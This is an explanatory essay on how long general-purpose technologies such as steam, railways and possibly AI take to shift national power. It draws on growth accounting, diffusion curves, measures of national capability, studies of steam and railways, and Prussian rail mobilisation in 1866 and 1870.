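# How Long General-Purpose Technologies Take to Shift National Power, from Steam to AI

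## General-purpose technologies, lags and measures of national power

A general-purpose technology is one that most of an economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). The first three raised productivity across whole economies only after decades, and their effect on the balance of power between states often came later still. Governments now ask how soon a country that gains much better AI than its rivals would become much richer or stronger, and this history bears on the answer.

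Whether a technology has made a country richer and whether it has made it militarily stronger are separate questions. An armed service can buy a new machine and change the course of a battle without any visible change in the country's productivity statistics. A country can also grow rich for half a century while keeping a small army.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its usual meaning in a 1995 paper. They described a technology that is pervasive, meaning that it spreads to most sectors. It also improves over time, so its users' costs keep falling, and it spawns innovation by making new products and processes easier to invent and produce.

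Electricity meets all the criteria. Factories, households, offices and tramways adopted it, generators and motors became cheaper and more efficient for decades, and cheap current enabled refrigerators, radio and the industrial smelting of aluminium. The spinning mule, which Samuel Crompton invented in 1779, does not qualify because it only spun fibre into yarn and had no use in industries such as coal mining or banking, although engineers improved it for a century and it helped make Lancashire the centre of the world's cotton trade.

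Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, puts AI in the same class as the steam engine, electricity and computers, and observes that practically every sector involves cognitive work. But technologies in this class do not all follow the same timetable. In *General purpose technologies* (2005), Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau compared electricity and information technology in the United States. They found that information technology improved much faster, judging by the fall in relative prices, but electricity spread faster and more evenly across sectors. Two cases are limited evidence, but they cast doubt on any forecast that infers AI's economic effect directly from its rate of technical improvement.

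### Four intervals between invention and power

A lag is the time between two events, so "electricity took forty years" is meaningless unless the speaker names both. Four intervals separate an invention from its effect on national power.

| Interval | Opening event | Closing event | Where the closing event shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention to product | A working demonstration | The first usable product | Sales and installations |
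| Product to wide use | The first usable product | Use by, say, half of the possible users | Surveys, censuses of machinery |
| Wide use to productivity | Wide use | A measurable productivity gain | National accounts |
| Productivity to superiority | A productivity lead over rivals | Economic or military superiority | Relative output; the results of wars |

These intervals overlap. A technology goes on improving while firms buy it, and some industries show gains before others have bought anything.

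The delay between wide use and measured productivity is the least intuitive of the four. Firms often have to spend on new layouts, skills, software and organisation before a new machine pays off. Economists call this spending complementary investment. In *General purpose technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau date the American electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and the information technology era from 1971, and they find that productivity growth slowed at the start of both. The new technologies may not have caused the slowdowns (the oil shock of 1973 fell early in the second era), but productivity did not jump when either technology arrived.

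How long a productivity lead takes to produce economic superiority depends partly on the difference in growth rates. If two economies start at equal size and one grows one percentage point a year faster, it needs about 70 years to become twice as large as the other. With a three-point advantage it needs about 23 years, and with ten points about seven. Military superiority can come sooner, because an armed service can use a product without waiting for the rest of the economy to become more productive.

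### The S-shaped curve of diffusion

Adoption is the first use of a technology by a person, firm, armed service or country. Diffusion is its spread among all the possible users, and into more of each user's work. Plotted over time, diffusion usually looks like a stretched S: slow, then fast, then slow again. A common explanation is imitation. People take up a technology when they see others using it, so the number of new users in a year depends both on how many users there are to copy and on how many non-users remain. At the start there are few to copy, and at the end few remain. The logistic formula describes this:

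F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here F(t) is the share of possible users who have the technology in year t, K is the ceiling that the share approaches, b sets the speed of adoption, and m is the year the share reaches half of K. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted the curve to the spread of hybrid corn across American states. Speeds, ceilings and starting dates differed from state to state, and he traced much of the difference to how profitable the new seed was in each place.

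Suppose that everyone will eventually use a technology (K is 100 per cent) and that b is 0.2. The share then takes 12 years to climb from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, another 11 to reach 50 per cent, and 11 more to reach 90 per cent. Someone who judged the technology after the first 12 years would find that 90 per cent of people were not yet using it, even though it was on course for universal use.

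If a rival country follows the same curve five years behind the leader, the gap between them is widest when the leader is at 62 per cent and the follower at 38, and then shrinks towards zero. The first-mover advantage from deploying earlier is therefore temporary. For a lasting lead, a country needs a steeper curve or a higher ceiling than its rival, or it must use the temporary gap to do something the rival cannot undo. Jeffrey Ding's *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers* uses differences in diffusion to explain power transitions, in which one great power overtakes another, while the older leading-sector theory explains them by monopoly profits in new, fast-growing industries.

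Adoption curves can overstate how much a technology is used, depending on what the statistician counts. A firm can count as an adopter as soon as one employee uses the new tool, even though the tool may be used for only a hundredth of the firm's work.

### Why a fast-improving sector can leave the total almost unmoved

Growth accounting is the standard way to estimate what a technology adds to an economy. It uses two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. In its basic form, the yearly contribution of a technology to labour productivity growth, in percentage points, is:

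contribution = (s × g) + (q × e)

The first term covers use of the technology, where s is its equipment's share of national income and g is the growth of that equipment per hour worked. The second term covers its manufacture, where q is the makers' output as a share of the economy and e is the growth of their total factor productivity.

If the equipment earns 1 per cent of national income and the stock of it per hour worked grows by 20 per cent a year, which is very fast, the first term is 0.2 percentage points. If the makers account for 0.5 per cent of the economy and become 10 per cent more efficient each year, the second term adds 0.05, for a total of 0.25 percentage points a year. At that rate, a country's economy would take almost 280 years to become twice as large as that of a country that started out equal but had no access to the technology.

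Faster technical progress does little to change this while the sector is small. If makers doubled their efficiency in a single year, they would add half a point to that year's growth, the same as a 1 per cent gain across half of the economy. Growth in the equipment's share of income does much more. If that share rises to 6 per cent while the growth of the stock slows to 15 per cent, the first term alone reaches 0.9 points. A technology can therefore contribute most to growth well after it has expanded fastest.

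The formula does not credit a general-purpose technology with the productivity gains it makes possible in other industries. When a factory owner uses electric motors to rearrange an entire building, the gain appears as total factor productivity in that owner's industry, and nothing in the accounts ties it to electricity. Zeytoon-Nejad notes that the greatest benefits of electrification came through productivity in other industries and not only in the electricity industry itself. Growth accounting therefore tends to understate the contribution of such technologies, and historians who use it have to argue about how much of the unexplained remainder a technology accounts for.

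### Measuring national power

Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, define power as a state's relative capability to get what it wants in international affairs. They explain that decades of work have produced no universal measure of power because it depends on context. An army that excels at high-intensity war may do badly against insurgents, and Britain was the superpower of its day when it lost its American colonies.

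Total output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the most common measure of national power because it limits how much a government can tax and mobilise. Comparisons of GDP depend on the method used. China's economy is larger than America's after adjusting for what money buys in each country, but smaller at market exchange rates. Output per person better indicates technical sophistication and how much a society has left after meeting basic needs, but it ignores a country's size, so using it alone would rank Luxembourg as a great power.

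Political scientists often combine several indicators. The best-known combination is the Composite Index of National Capability, which comes with the Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set covering 1816 to 2022. The index averages a state's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A state with 20 per cent of the world's people, 10 per cent of its city dwellers, 30 per cent of its iron and steel production, 25 per cent of its energy consumption, 10 per cent of its military personnel and 25 per cent of its military spending scores 0.20. According to the documentation of peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a software tool for handling the data, the United States in 1945 has the highest score on record.

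Equal weights make the index easy to compute, but they also let one wrong entry greatly change a country's score. Because of a typing error, an earlier version listed Russia's military personnel for 2000 as 15.2 million instead of 1.004 million. When the Correlates of War compilers corrected the entry, Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

The index's choice of components is a deeper problem for studying new technology. Daniels and Chang argue that major innovations change what power consists of: railways made steel more important, the internal combustion engine did the same for oil, and nuclear weapons for uranium. For AI, they name data, skilled scientists and engineers, computing power, and organisations that have adapted to use AI. The index includes none of these, so it would register a shift in power caused by AI late and indirectly, perhaps first through data centres' electricity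 consumption.

Michael Beckley, a political scientist, raised a different objection in 2018. GDP and the composite index both measure gross resources, so they overrate populous countries, which spend much of what they produce on feeding, policing and protecting their own people. The net resources left over are what matter in a contest. As a rough proxy for them, Beckley multiplied GDP by GDP per person, and argued that the result matched the winners of past wars and disputes better than the gross measures did.

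GDP and Beckley's product rank China and Britain differently in 1870. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for that year, in 1990 dollars, China produced about $190 billion and Britain about $100 billion, but output per person was about $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain. By GDP, China was almost twice as strong as Britain, while by Beckley's product Britain was three times as strong, which fits China's earlier defeats in the two Opium Wars. The fit is loose, though, because on Maddison's figures for 1820 the same product still favours China by about two to one, only two decades before the first defeat.

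Beckley's net measure multiplies GDP by output per person. Because GDP is itself population times output per person, output per person counts twice. A country that doubled its output per person with a constant population would double its GDP but quadruple its score. If the net measure is right, a productivity lead should turn into power sooner than GDP alone would indicate.

No measure of a country's resources captures how its government decides to use them. Daniels and Chang note that in 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its output, which works out to one-fiftieth of American power on Beckley's measure. Japan still built a navy that could challenge the American one in war, though it lost that war in under four years.

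### Kennedy's chain from growth to military position

The historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, a bestseller of the late 1980s, is the most widely read account of how economic change becomes military change. *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux* (Kennedy, 2023) restates its argument. Breakthroughs in technology and organisation favour some societies over others, so their economies grow at different rates. This shifts their relative productive capacity, on which a state's military and imperial position ultimately depends.

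*Beware of Historians Bearing False Analogies* (Rostow, 1988) lists three general propositions from Kennedy's book, one of which is that a nation's military and territorial influence trails its relative economic strength. Kennedy argued that countries with rising economies often prefer getting rich to buying arms, as Britain did in the 1860s and the United States in the 1890s, and that their priorities may look quite different half a century later. The lag between economic strength and influence is thus largely political. On Rostow's figures, American military spending fell from 13.2 per cent of national output at the peak of the Korean War to 6.5 per cent at the end of 1987, though the economy had not collapsed.

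Rostow, an economic historian who had served in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, thought the chain too simple. Habsburg Spain and Napoleonic France exhausted themselves trying to dominate a continent that combined against them, whereas Britain lost ground mainly because other countries learned to industrialise. Only the British case is about the spread of technology. A rival's growth also does not always reduce a state's power. Much of the economic catching-up that worried Americans in 1988 was happening in allied countries.

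Japan, the favourite challenger of 1988, has since stagnated, and American power has risen in relative terms, which counts against quick readings of the theory. Kennedy holds that the old economic forces are still at work, but concedes that shifts in relative GDP do not now seem to be directly changing the order of states at the top. Rostow thought that the critical factor in economic competition was how quickly entrepreneurs put new technologies to work in production, and that this had little to do with the military budget.

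## Steam engines and railways in the British and American economies

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Sixty years later, water wheels still supplied as much of Britain's power as steam engines did, and steam had raised output per worker across the economy by only about 1 per cent. Most of the gains came after 1850, when Britain was already the world's leading industrial economy. Railways opened in the United States in 1830 and spread much faster, but economists' estimates of what they had added to national output by 1890 range from a few per cent to about a quarter.

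### Why Watt's engine changed little for sixty years

The standard engine before Watt was Thomas Newcomen's, which pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the outside air pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. The water also cooled the cylinder, so the steam for the next stroke had to heat it again. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) puts coal consumption at about 30 pounds per horsepower per hour for Newcomen's engines and 12.5 for Watt's.

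Even after that large saving, a 20-horsepower mill engine burned well over a ton of coal in a twelve-hour day. A colliery owner could use coal straight from the pit, but a mill owner far from the coalfields had to pay to transport it. Water wheels needed no fuel, and millwrights were improving them too, partly by building them with iron. Watt's engine also used steam barely above atmospheric pressure, so it needed a big, expensive cylinder to produce a modest amount of power.

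| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower in Britain | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

Crafts's steam power costs are for a textile mill near cheap coal, except the 1760 figure, which is for a mine pump. Watt's patent kept some rival designs off the market until it expired in 1800, but it cannot be the main reason for the delay, because costs were no lower in 1830 than in 1800.

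Steam engines also had few suitable uses. Manchester, the centre of the cotton boom, had only about 32 of them in 1800. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms and most services used practically none. American manufacturers, who had plenty of fast rivers, adopted steam even more slowly, and it overtook water as their source of power only in the 1860s.

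### Steam's contribution to British productivity, 1760–1910

Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the yearly growth of British labour productivity, measured as output per worker. His estimates, in percentage points a year, combine the contributions of growth in steam equipment and gains in the efficiency of steam power and transport.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
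|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam's contribution to productivity peaked between 1850 and 1870. Crafts gives two figures for the lag between Watt's invention in 1769 and steam's major effect on productivity, about 80 years and about 100 years. These roughly match the time from 1769 to the start and end of the peak period.

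Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year in both 1800–1830 and 1870–1910. But income from steam engines was only 0.4 per cent of national income in the early period, compared with 2.2 per cent in the later one. Steam therefore added little to economic growth before 1830, and about five times as much in the later period.

Steam never accounted for most of British growth. In Crafts's growth accounts, output per worker rose by roughly 0.4 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831, and steam accounted for about a twenty-fifth of that growth. From 1831 to 1873, output per worker rose by about 1.15 per cent a year, and steam's share was roughly a quarter.

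Like other growth accounts, these figures leave out spillovers, the gains in industries that used the technology. Crafts argues that there were hardly any before 1850. Inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, and Birmingham and Manchester had already grown large with the help of canals. After 1850 the spillovers may have been considerable. The American Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, had valves that kept its power steady, and it helped manufacturers run bigger factories. Including spillovers would therefore probably raise the later figures most, and the long delay would remain.

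### How high pressure changed the economics

In a low-pressure engine, the atmosphere does most of the pushing, at about 15 pounds per square inch. Steam at 60 pounds pushes several times harder, so a smaller engine can produce the same power. If the valve closes early in the stroke, the trapped steam keeps pushing as it expands, which gets more work out of each pound of coal. Coal consumption fell to about 5 pounds per horsepower per hour by the mid-nineteenth century and to 2 pounds in the early twentieth. The purchase price of a horsepower also fell, from £60 in 1830 to £25 in 1870.

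Engineers knew about high-pressure steam long before most manufacturers used it. Early in the nineteenth century, Arthur Woolf built high-pressure engines in Cornwall, where tin miners paid a great deal for coal. By the early 1830s the Cornish improvements were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year, but Cornish engines made up only 5 to 10 per cent of Britain's steam power. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and needed very steady motion for spinning, so the engine was not worth its extra cost to them. This changed after the invention of the stronger Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. From about 1850 the new theory of heat also explained why high pressure saved fuel, and engineers put much more effort into it.

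Steamships made their contribution latest of the three because fuel economy mattered even more at sea, where every ton of coal on board displaced a ton of cargo. A steamship crossed the Atlantic without stopping in 1838, but ships of that generation burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. Consumption halved by the early 1850s and halved again by 1870, when steamers could make money on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, with cheap steel for lighter hulls, they could sail profitably from Britain to the Far East.

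Railways could develop without the Lancashire boiler because locomotives had to be compact and so used high pressure from the beginning. George and Robert Stephenson's *Rocket* of 1829 ran at about 50 pounds per square inch. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, about 7,000 miles of track were in use by the early 1850s, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30 per cent of a year's national output. Investors had supplied this capital within a single generation, and the railways' contribution to productivity peaked correspondingly early.

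### Why Britain's lead came before the gains from steam

The Maddison Project estimates that output per person in the Netherlands was about 35 per cent higher than in Britain in 1760 and stayed higher until 1808. By 1840 Britain was about 10 per cent ahead of the Netherlands and 75 per cent ahead of France. The exact date when Britain took the lead is somewhat uncertain, because in 1808 the Dutch were under French control and had lost much of their sea trade, so part of the change was Dutch decline. But other indicators also point to the early nineteenth century. Trend growth in British industrial output rose after 1815 from 2 per cent a year to a peak of 3.8 per cent around 1825.

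Steam was then adding only 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth, so it cannot explain much of Britain's lead. It also does not explain Britain's command of the sea, which the navy secured with sailing ships at Trafalgar in 1805.

Technologies other than steam explain much of the acceleration in British labour productivity. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, attributes all of it to technological change when the new equipment that embodied the technology is counted, even though steam's contribution was small and late. It is harder to say which technologies mattered most, and the leading-sector theory and Jeffrey Ding's diffusion-based account disagree on this.

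Cotton is the leading-sector theory's natural candidate. British cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, after inventions such as James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame, and cotton's share of Britain's major exports went from 1 per cent in 1750 to almost 40 per cent in 1801. Ding, who studies the years 1780 to 1840, thinks that the industry was too small to carry the economy. It made up only about 8 per cent of industrial production in 1815. Between 1800 and 1860 it accounted for 43 per cent of the growth in exports but only 8 per cent of the growth in national income. Its expansion was also slowing from the 1780s, well before British industry as a whole sped up. (It still grew faster than the rest of industry until 1860, so the slowdown is weaker evidence than the industry's size.)

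In Ding's account, iron and the machines made from it were central. Henry Cort's puddling process of 1784 let ironmasters turn pig iron into wrought iron with coal instead of scarce charcoal. Machine builders used the cheap iron and devised tools, such as boring mills and all-iron lathes, that could shape parts precisely. These tools were still fairly crude in 1815 but improved rapidly over the next two decades. Mechanical engineering's share of British patents rose from 18 per cent in the 1780s to 34 per cent in the 1830s. The benefit came from printers, farmers, food processors and builders at home, who bought better and cheaper equipment. Selling iron abroad contributed hardly anything, since iron was only 2 per cent of manufactured exports in both 1814–16 and 1834–36.

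This account depends on productivity having risen in many industries, and economic historians disagree about whether it did. Deirdre McCloskey attributed 46 per cent of British productivity growth between 1780 and 1860 to industries and services outside farming, textiles, iron and transport. In 1985 Crafts put the share at 10 per cent, though he later conceded that it might be higher. Trade figures support the broader view. Peter Temin found that Britain's exports of other manufactures, such as glass, carriages and weapons, kept pace with its cotton exports through the first half of the nineteenth century. If productivity in those industries had stagnated, they should have lost customers to foreign competitors.

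France knew about the same machines. French workshops had made 759 of the 946 engines at work in the country in 1833, and Boulton and Watt, the firm that sold Watt's engine, exported only 110 engines between 1775 and 1825. In Ding's view, France had too few ordinary mechanics who could install a machine, adapt it and keep it running. Its best engineering school, the École Polytechnique, trained an elite, and until the mid-1830s only a third of its graduates went into private business. Britain had worse formal schooling but far more places where working mechanics could pick up technical knowledge. By 1850 it had around 700 mechanics' institutes, which offered lectures and libraries to artisans.

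The skills argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the two countries' stocks of mechanics well enough to say how much of the gap skills explain. Britain also had cheap coal, deep capital markets and an empire, and its factories escaped the invasions that the Napoleonic Wars brought to the continent. In a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said that he does not offer his book as the overarching explanation of Britain's rise to great power. He examines only how technology drove that rise, if it did.

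### Fogel's social saving

American railways grew from nothing in 1830 to about 30,000 miles in 1860 and more than 160,000 in 1890. Most historians assumed that the country's growth had depended on them. Robert Fogel tested this assumption in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) by asking how much more Americans would have paid in 1890 to move the same goods without trains. He called the difference the social saving. For farm products shipped between regions, he calculated it as follows:

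1. He fixed the freight: the wheat, corn, beef and pork that actually went from the Midwest to the East and South in 1890, over the same routes.
2. He priced it at railway rates, and then at the rates charged by boats on lakes, rivers and canals. The boats came out $38 million cheaper.
3. He added the costs that boat rates left out: $6 million for damaged cargo, $16 million for transferring goods between vessels, $23 million for extra wagon haulage, $48 million for the larger stocks that merchants would have needed because boats were slow and canals froze in winter, and $18 million for canals that taxpayers had paid for.
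4. With these included, the boats were $73 million dearer than the trains. That was the social saving, and it came to 0.6 per cent of a national output of about $12 billion.

Railways made a bigger difference in getting crops from the farm to the nearest market, because the alternative there was often a horse and wagon. Fogel put this gain at 2.1 per cent of national output, which brought the total for agriculture to 2.7 per cent. He thought that another 5,000 miles of canals and better roads would have reduced the gain. Extending the method to all freight, he estimated just under 5 per cent. This means that without railways the United States would have reached its 1890 level of output perhaps a year or two later.

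He regarded such figures as upper limits, because people would have adapted by shipping less or farming elsewhere. Crafts notes that the social saving equals the efficiency term in growth accounting, so it leaves out the contribution of capital. The economic historian Paul David made the more basic objection that cheap transport lets a factory serve more customers and so lower its costs, an effect missed by a calculation that holds the amount of freight fixed. The boat rates of 1890 might also have been much higher if boats had been carrying everything.

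### Market access and the value of farmland

By 1890, American railways were almost everywhere and affected even places without them, as Hornbeck (2025) points out in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*. This makes it hard to measure their effect by comparing places with and without railways, an obvious alternative to Fogel's method. A new line in Iowa could lower the price that a farmer in Ohio got for wheat, so even a county whose own tracks had not changed was no longer a fair comparison.

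Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, dealt with this by calculating each county's market access, which depends on how many people its farmers could sell to and how cheaply they could reach them. In simplified form:

market access of county A = sum over all other counties B of (population of B × cost of trade between A and B^(−θ))

The cost is a multiple of the price at the farm gate, so a cost of 1.5 means that freight adds half to the price. The parameter θ measures how quickly trade falls as costs rise. If θ is 4 and a railway cuts the cost of reaching a city from 1.5 to 1.25, the city's contribution to the county's market access roughly doubles.

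The two economists built a database of railways and waterways and found the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. Differences in cost between routes came mostly from wagon haulage, because at the rates they used, hauling a ton 27 miles by wagon cost about as much as sending it 1,000 miles by train. They then compared changes in market access between 1870 and 1890 with changes in the value of farmland, reasoning that buyers pay more for land whose crops can reach more customers. Where market access rose by 10 per cent, land values rose by about 11 per cent.

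Donaldson and Hornbeck first estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 64 per cent, then lowered the figure to 60 per cent in the version they published in 2016. Extra canals would have offset only 13 per cent of the loss and better country roads 20 per cent, so the substitutes Fogel had relied on were rather poor.

The 64 per cent fall in land values cannot be compared directly with Fogel's 2.7 per cent of national output, because land value is a stock and the yearly income from farmland was only a small part of output. Converted to a yearly loss, the fall comes to a little over 3 per cent of output, which is close to Fogel's estimate for agriculture even though the method was quite different.

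### Why the estimate for manufacturing is so much larger

Hornbeck and Rotemberg reached the much higher figure in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* by applying the market-access method to factories. They estimate that without railways, the productivity of the whole American economy in 1890 would have been about a quarter lower.

Their result depends on how much the economy gains when a factory expands. In a perfectly efficient economy, a mill owner hires workers and buys materials until the last $100 spent on them brings in $100 worth of goods. Suppose instead that the last $100 brings in $120, because the owner cannot borrow enough to expand or limits output to keep prices high. Each additional $100 of inputs then gives the economy an extra $20, even if the mill's methods do not improve. Railways brought mills more customers and cheaper materials, and many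 of them grew. Fogel counted the saving on freight but assumed that the rest of the economy had no such gap between the cost of inputs and the value they produced.

| Study | What it measures for 1890 | Loss without railways |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Extra cost of moving farm products | 2.7% of national output |
| Fogel | Extra cost of moving all freight | Just under 5% of national output |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Fall in the value of farmland | 64% of land value, or a little over 3% of national output |
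| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Fall in productivity, including gains from factory expansion | About a quarter |

The larger estimate is reliable only if it measures the gaps between costs and value accurately. If census takers missed some of the manufacturers' costs, it overstates both the gaps and the benefit of the railways. Still, nineteenth-century American manufacturing, with its patchy banking and local monopolies, is unlikely to have been perfectly efficient, so Fogel's 5 per cent is probably too low as an upper limit.

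The choice affects any estimate of how fast a technology changes an economy. A 3 per cent loss implies that railways added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth between 1830 and 1890, while a loss of a quarter implies almost 0.5 points, nearly twice Crafts's peak figure for railways in Britain.

### Whether railways are a general-purpose technology

Economists disagree on whether railways count as a general-purpose technology like steam and electricity. Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw included them in a long list with the waterwheel, motor vehicles, lasers and the internet. The length of such lists led David and Wright (1999) to worry, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, that the concept "may be getting out of hand". They suggested that some of the entries were really branches of a deeper breakthrough. Alexander Field later reviewed eleven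 studies and found 26 innovations on at least one list, but only steam, electricity and information technology on every list.

Ding follows Field and another economic historian, Joel Mokyr, in not counting railways as a general-purpose technology, mainly because they lack a variety of uses. Railways only provide transport, whereas a steam engine can pump a mine, spin cotton or drive a ship. The case for including railways is that nearly every industry needs transport, and that cheap transport made new kinds of business possible, such as sending chilled meat from Chicago to New York. Crafts takes a middle position and treats the railway as one form that steam power took as it developed.

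The measured lag depends on whether railways count as part of steam or as a separate technology. Counted separately, railways made their largest contribution to productivity only 20 to 40 years after the first major British line opened in 1830. Excluding them from Crafts's totals leaves steam contributing 0.15 percentage points a year in 1850–1870 and 0.24 in 1870–1910, which moves steam's peak to more than a century after Watt's patent.

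## Railways in the wars of 1866 and 1870

Prussia, the largest of the north German states, defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866. In 1870–71 it led the other German states to victory over France, and its king became emperor of a united Germany. In both wars the Prussian army travelled to the frontier by train, on lines that companies and governments had built mainly for trade. Between 1850 and 1870, the army itself developed a method of planning and controlling the traffic.

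### From marching to timetables

In 1830 a British regiment travelled 34 miles on the new Liverpool and Manchester line in two hours, a distance that took two days to march (Pratt, *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest*, 1915). Many officers still doubted that trains could carry an army. A Berlin pamphlet of 1836 calculated that a corps with all its equipment would need twenty days to travel by rail as far as it could march in sixteen (Kelley, *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads*, 2022). Prussia made the first large trial in 1846, when it sent a corps of more than 12,000 men to Cracow on two lines. Later movements were bigger and generally much faster.

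| Movement | Men | Days | Men per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrians to the Silesian border, 1850 | 75,000 | 26 | 2,900 |
| French from Paris towards Italy, April 1859 | 76,000 | 10 | 7,600 |
| Prussians to the Austrian and Saxon borders, 1866 | 197,000 | 21 | 9,400 |
| French to the German border, 1870 | 300,000 | 19 | 15,800 |
| Germans to the French border, 1870 (main movement) | 350,000 | 11 | 31,800 |

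Neither Prussia nor Austria gained time from its railways in 1850, when they nearly went to war over the leadership of Germany. Prussia called up about half a million men and sent many of them towards the border by train, but nobody had worked out which unit would travel on which train. Regiments lost their equipment, battalions shuttled between stations, and some arrived to find nothing to eat. Prussia backed down. HistoryNet attributes this to Austria's movement of troops by rail, which Kelley describes as smooth. Pratt, however, writes that the Austrians had single tracks, too few staff and no transport regulations, and that they took 26 days to travel 150 miles, which they could have marched in the same time.

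Helmuth von Moltke became chief of the Prussian general staff, the army's central planning body, in 1857. He had sat on the board of the Berlin–Hamburg Railway and written a guide to choosing railway routes. Under him, each train carried one complete battalion, squadron or battery the whole way, so soldiers arrived with their officers and equipment. The telegraph cut the time needed to send mobilisation orders from five days to one. Troops practised loading wagons, and in 1859 a corps in the remote province of Posen completed a trial mobilisation in 29 days. In 1864 Moltke gave the general staff a permanent railway section. The historian Dennis Showalter shows in *Railroads and Rifles* (1976) that the army was slow to accept these reforms. In the 1850s most staff officers still valued trains mainly for defence, as a way to rush reinforcements to a threatened fortress.

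The planners started from each line's capacity. On a single track, opposing trains can pass only where there is a second track, so returning empty trains hold up loaded ones. In 1866 the Prussians counted on eight trains a day per line, which would deliver a corps of about 30,000 men, with its horses, guns and wagons, in two weeks. Additional lines therefore saved far more time than faster locomotives. Moltke preferred building railways to fortresses and reckoned that one more line across the country saved two days in assembling an army, in a remark quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *War and distance*.

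Many companies and governments owned the lines, so the army also needed a way to direct them. In 1866 a staff officer and a trade ministry official in Berlin took joint charge of military traffic. The officer made sure army trains had priority, and the official kept the army from demanding things a railway could not do. A similar pair, one military official and one railway official, managed each line and even decided where the troops would stop to eat.

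### Five lines against one in 1866

In his *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria* of 2 April 1866, Moltke calculated that five railway lines would let Prussia assemble its army on the Saxon and Bohemian borders in 25 days. Austria had only one line into Bohemia and would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men there. Bavaria might side with Austria, but Moltke worried less about its roughly 40,000 soldiers than about a Bavarian railway to Prague that could shorten the Austrian timetable by about 15 days. He wanted to mobilise at once.

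By Welsh's dates, Austria ordered full mobilisation on 27 April, but Prussia waited until 12 May because King Wilhelm did not want to look like the aggressor. Prussian trains then carried 197,000 men, 55,000 horses and 5,300 wagons to the frontier between 16 May and 5 June. Austria took about six weeks, partly because it relied on a single railway line. Its government also feared revolts and kept regiments away from their home provinces, so recalled soldiers had to cross the empire to reach their units.

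Going by these dates, both armies would have been assembled in early June. Prussia's railways had cancelled out Austria's head start but had not put Prussia weeks ahead. Catching up still mattered a great deal, because when the Prussians crossed into Bohemia on 23 June, the Austrians could not gather enough men near the border to beat the invading columns one at a time.

The Prussians advanced in three separate armies partly because the five railway lines ended at points spread along 300 miles of frontier. Moltke planned to unite the armies inside Bohemia, which was risky because a concentrated enemy might have attacked one before the others could help. On 3 July, near Königgrätz, two of them attacked the Austrians from the front, and the third arrived from the north and broke into their flank, a manoeuvre that made Moltke famous.

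### Why France gained less from a better network

Between 1867 and 1870 the Prussian general staff cut its planned time for assembling the army on the frontier from 32 days to 24 and then to 20. Nine railway lines were available for war with France, six in northern Germany and three in the south. Mobilisation began in mid-July 1870, and from 24 July to 3 August 1,200 trains carried 350,000 men, 87,000 horses and 8,400 guns and road vehicles. That is about 12 trains a day on each line, 50 per cent more than the planners had counted on in 1866. But on one route the second train took 90 hours instead of the planned 40, and Pratt calls the supposed perfection of German rail transport "merely one of the fictions of history".

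France started with better track. Mitchell (1992) explains in *The Great Train Race* that state engineers held French companies to strict standards, while German builders tended to lay single track. Germany and Austria had 62 separate railway administrations, according to a French report. French generals knew that Germany could raise more men and hoped to make up for it by moving first. The railway companies sent the first troop train from Paris within 24 hours of the government's request and had carried almost 187,000 men by 26 July, when the main German movement was only three days old.

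The French army wasted this lead. Prussia brought its regiments up to full strength at home and then moved them as complete units. France sent regiments off at peacetime strength while their reservists followed separately. A regiment might fill only a third of its train, and stationmasters either sent the carriages away half empty or filled them with strangers. One general telegraphed Paris on reaching Belfort: "Not found my Brigade. Not found General of Division. What should I do?" By August, the station at Reims needed guards against 4,000 to 5,000 stray soldiers who wanted to plunder supply wagons.

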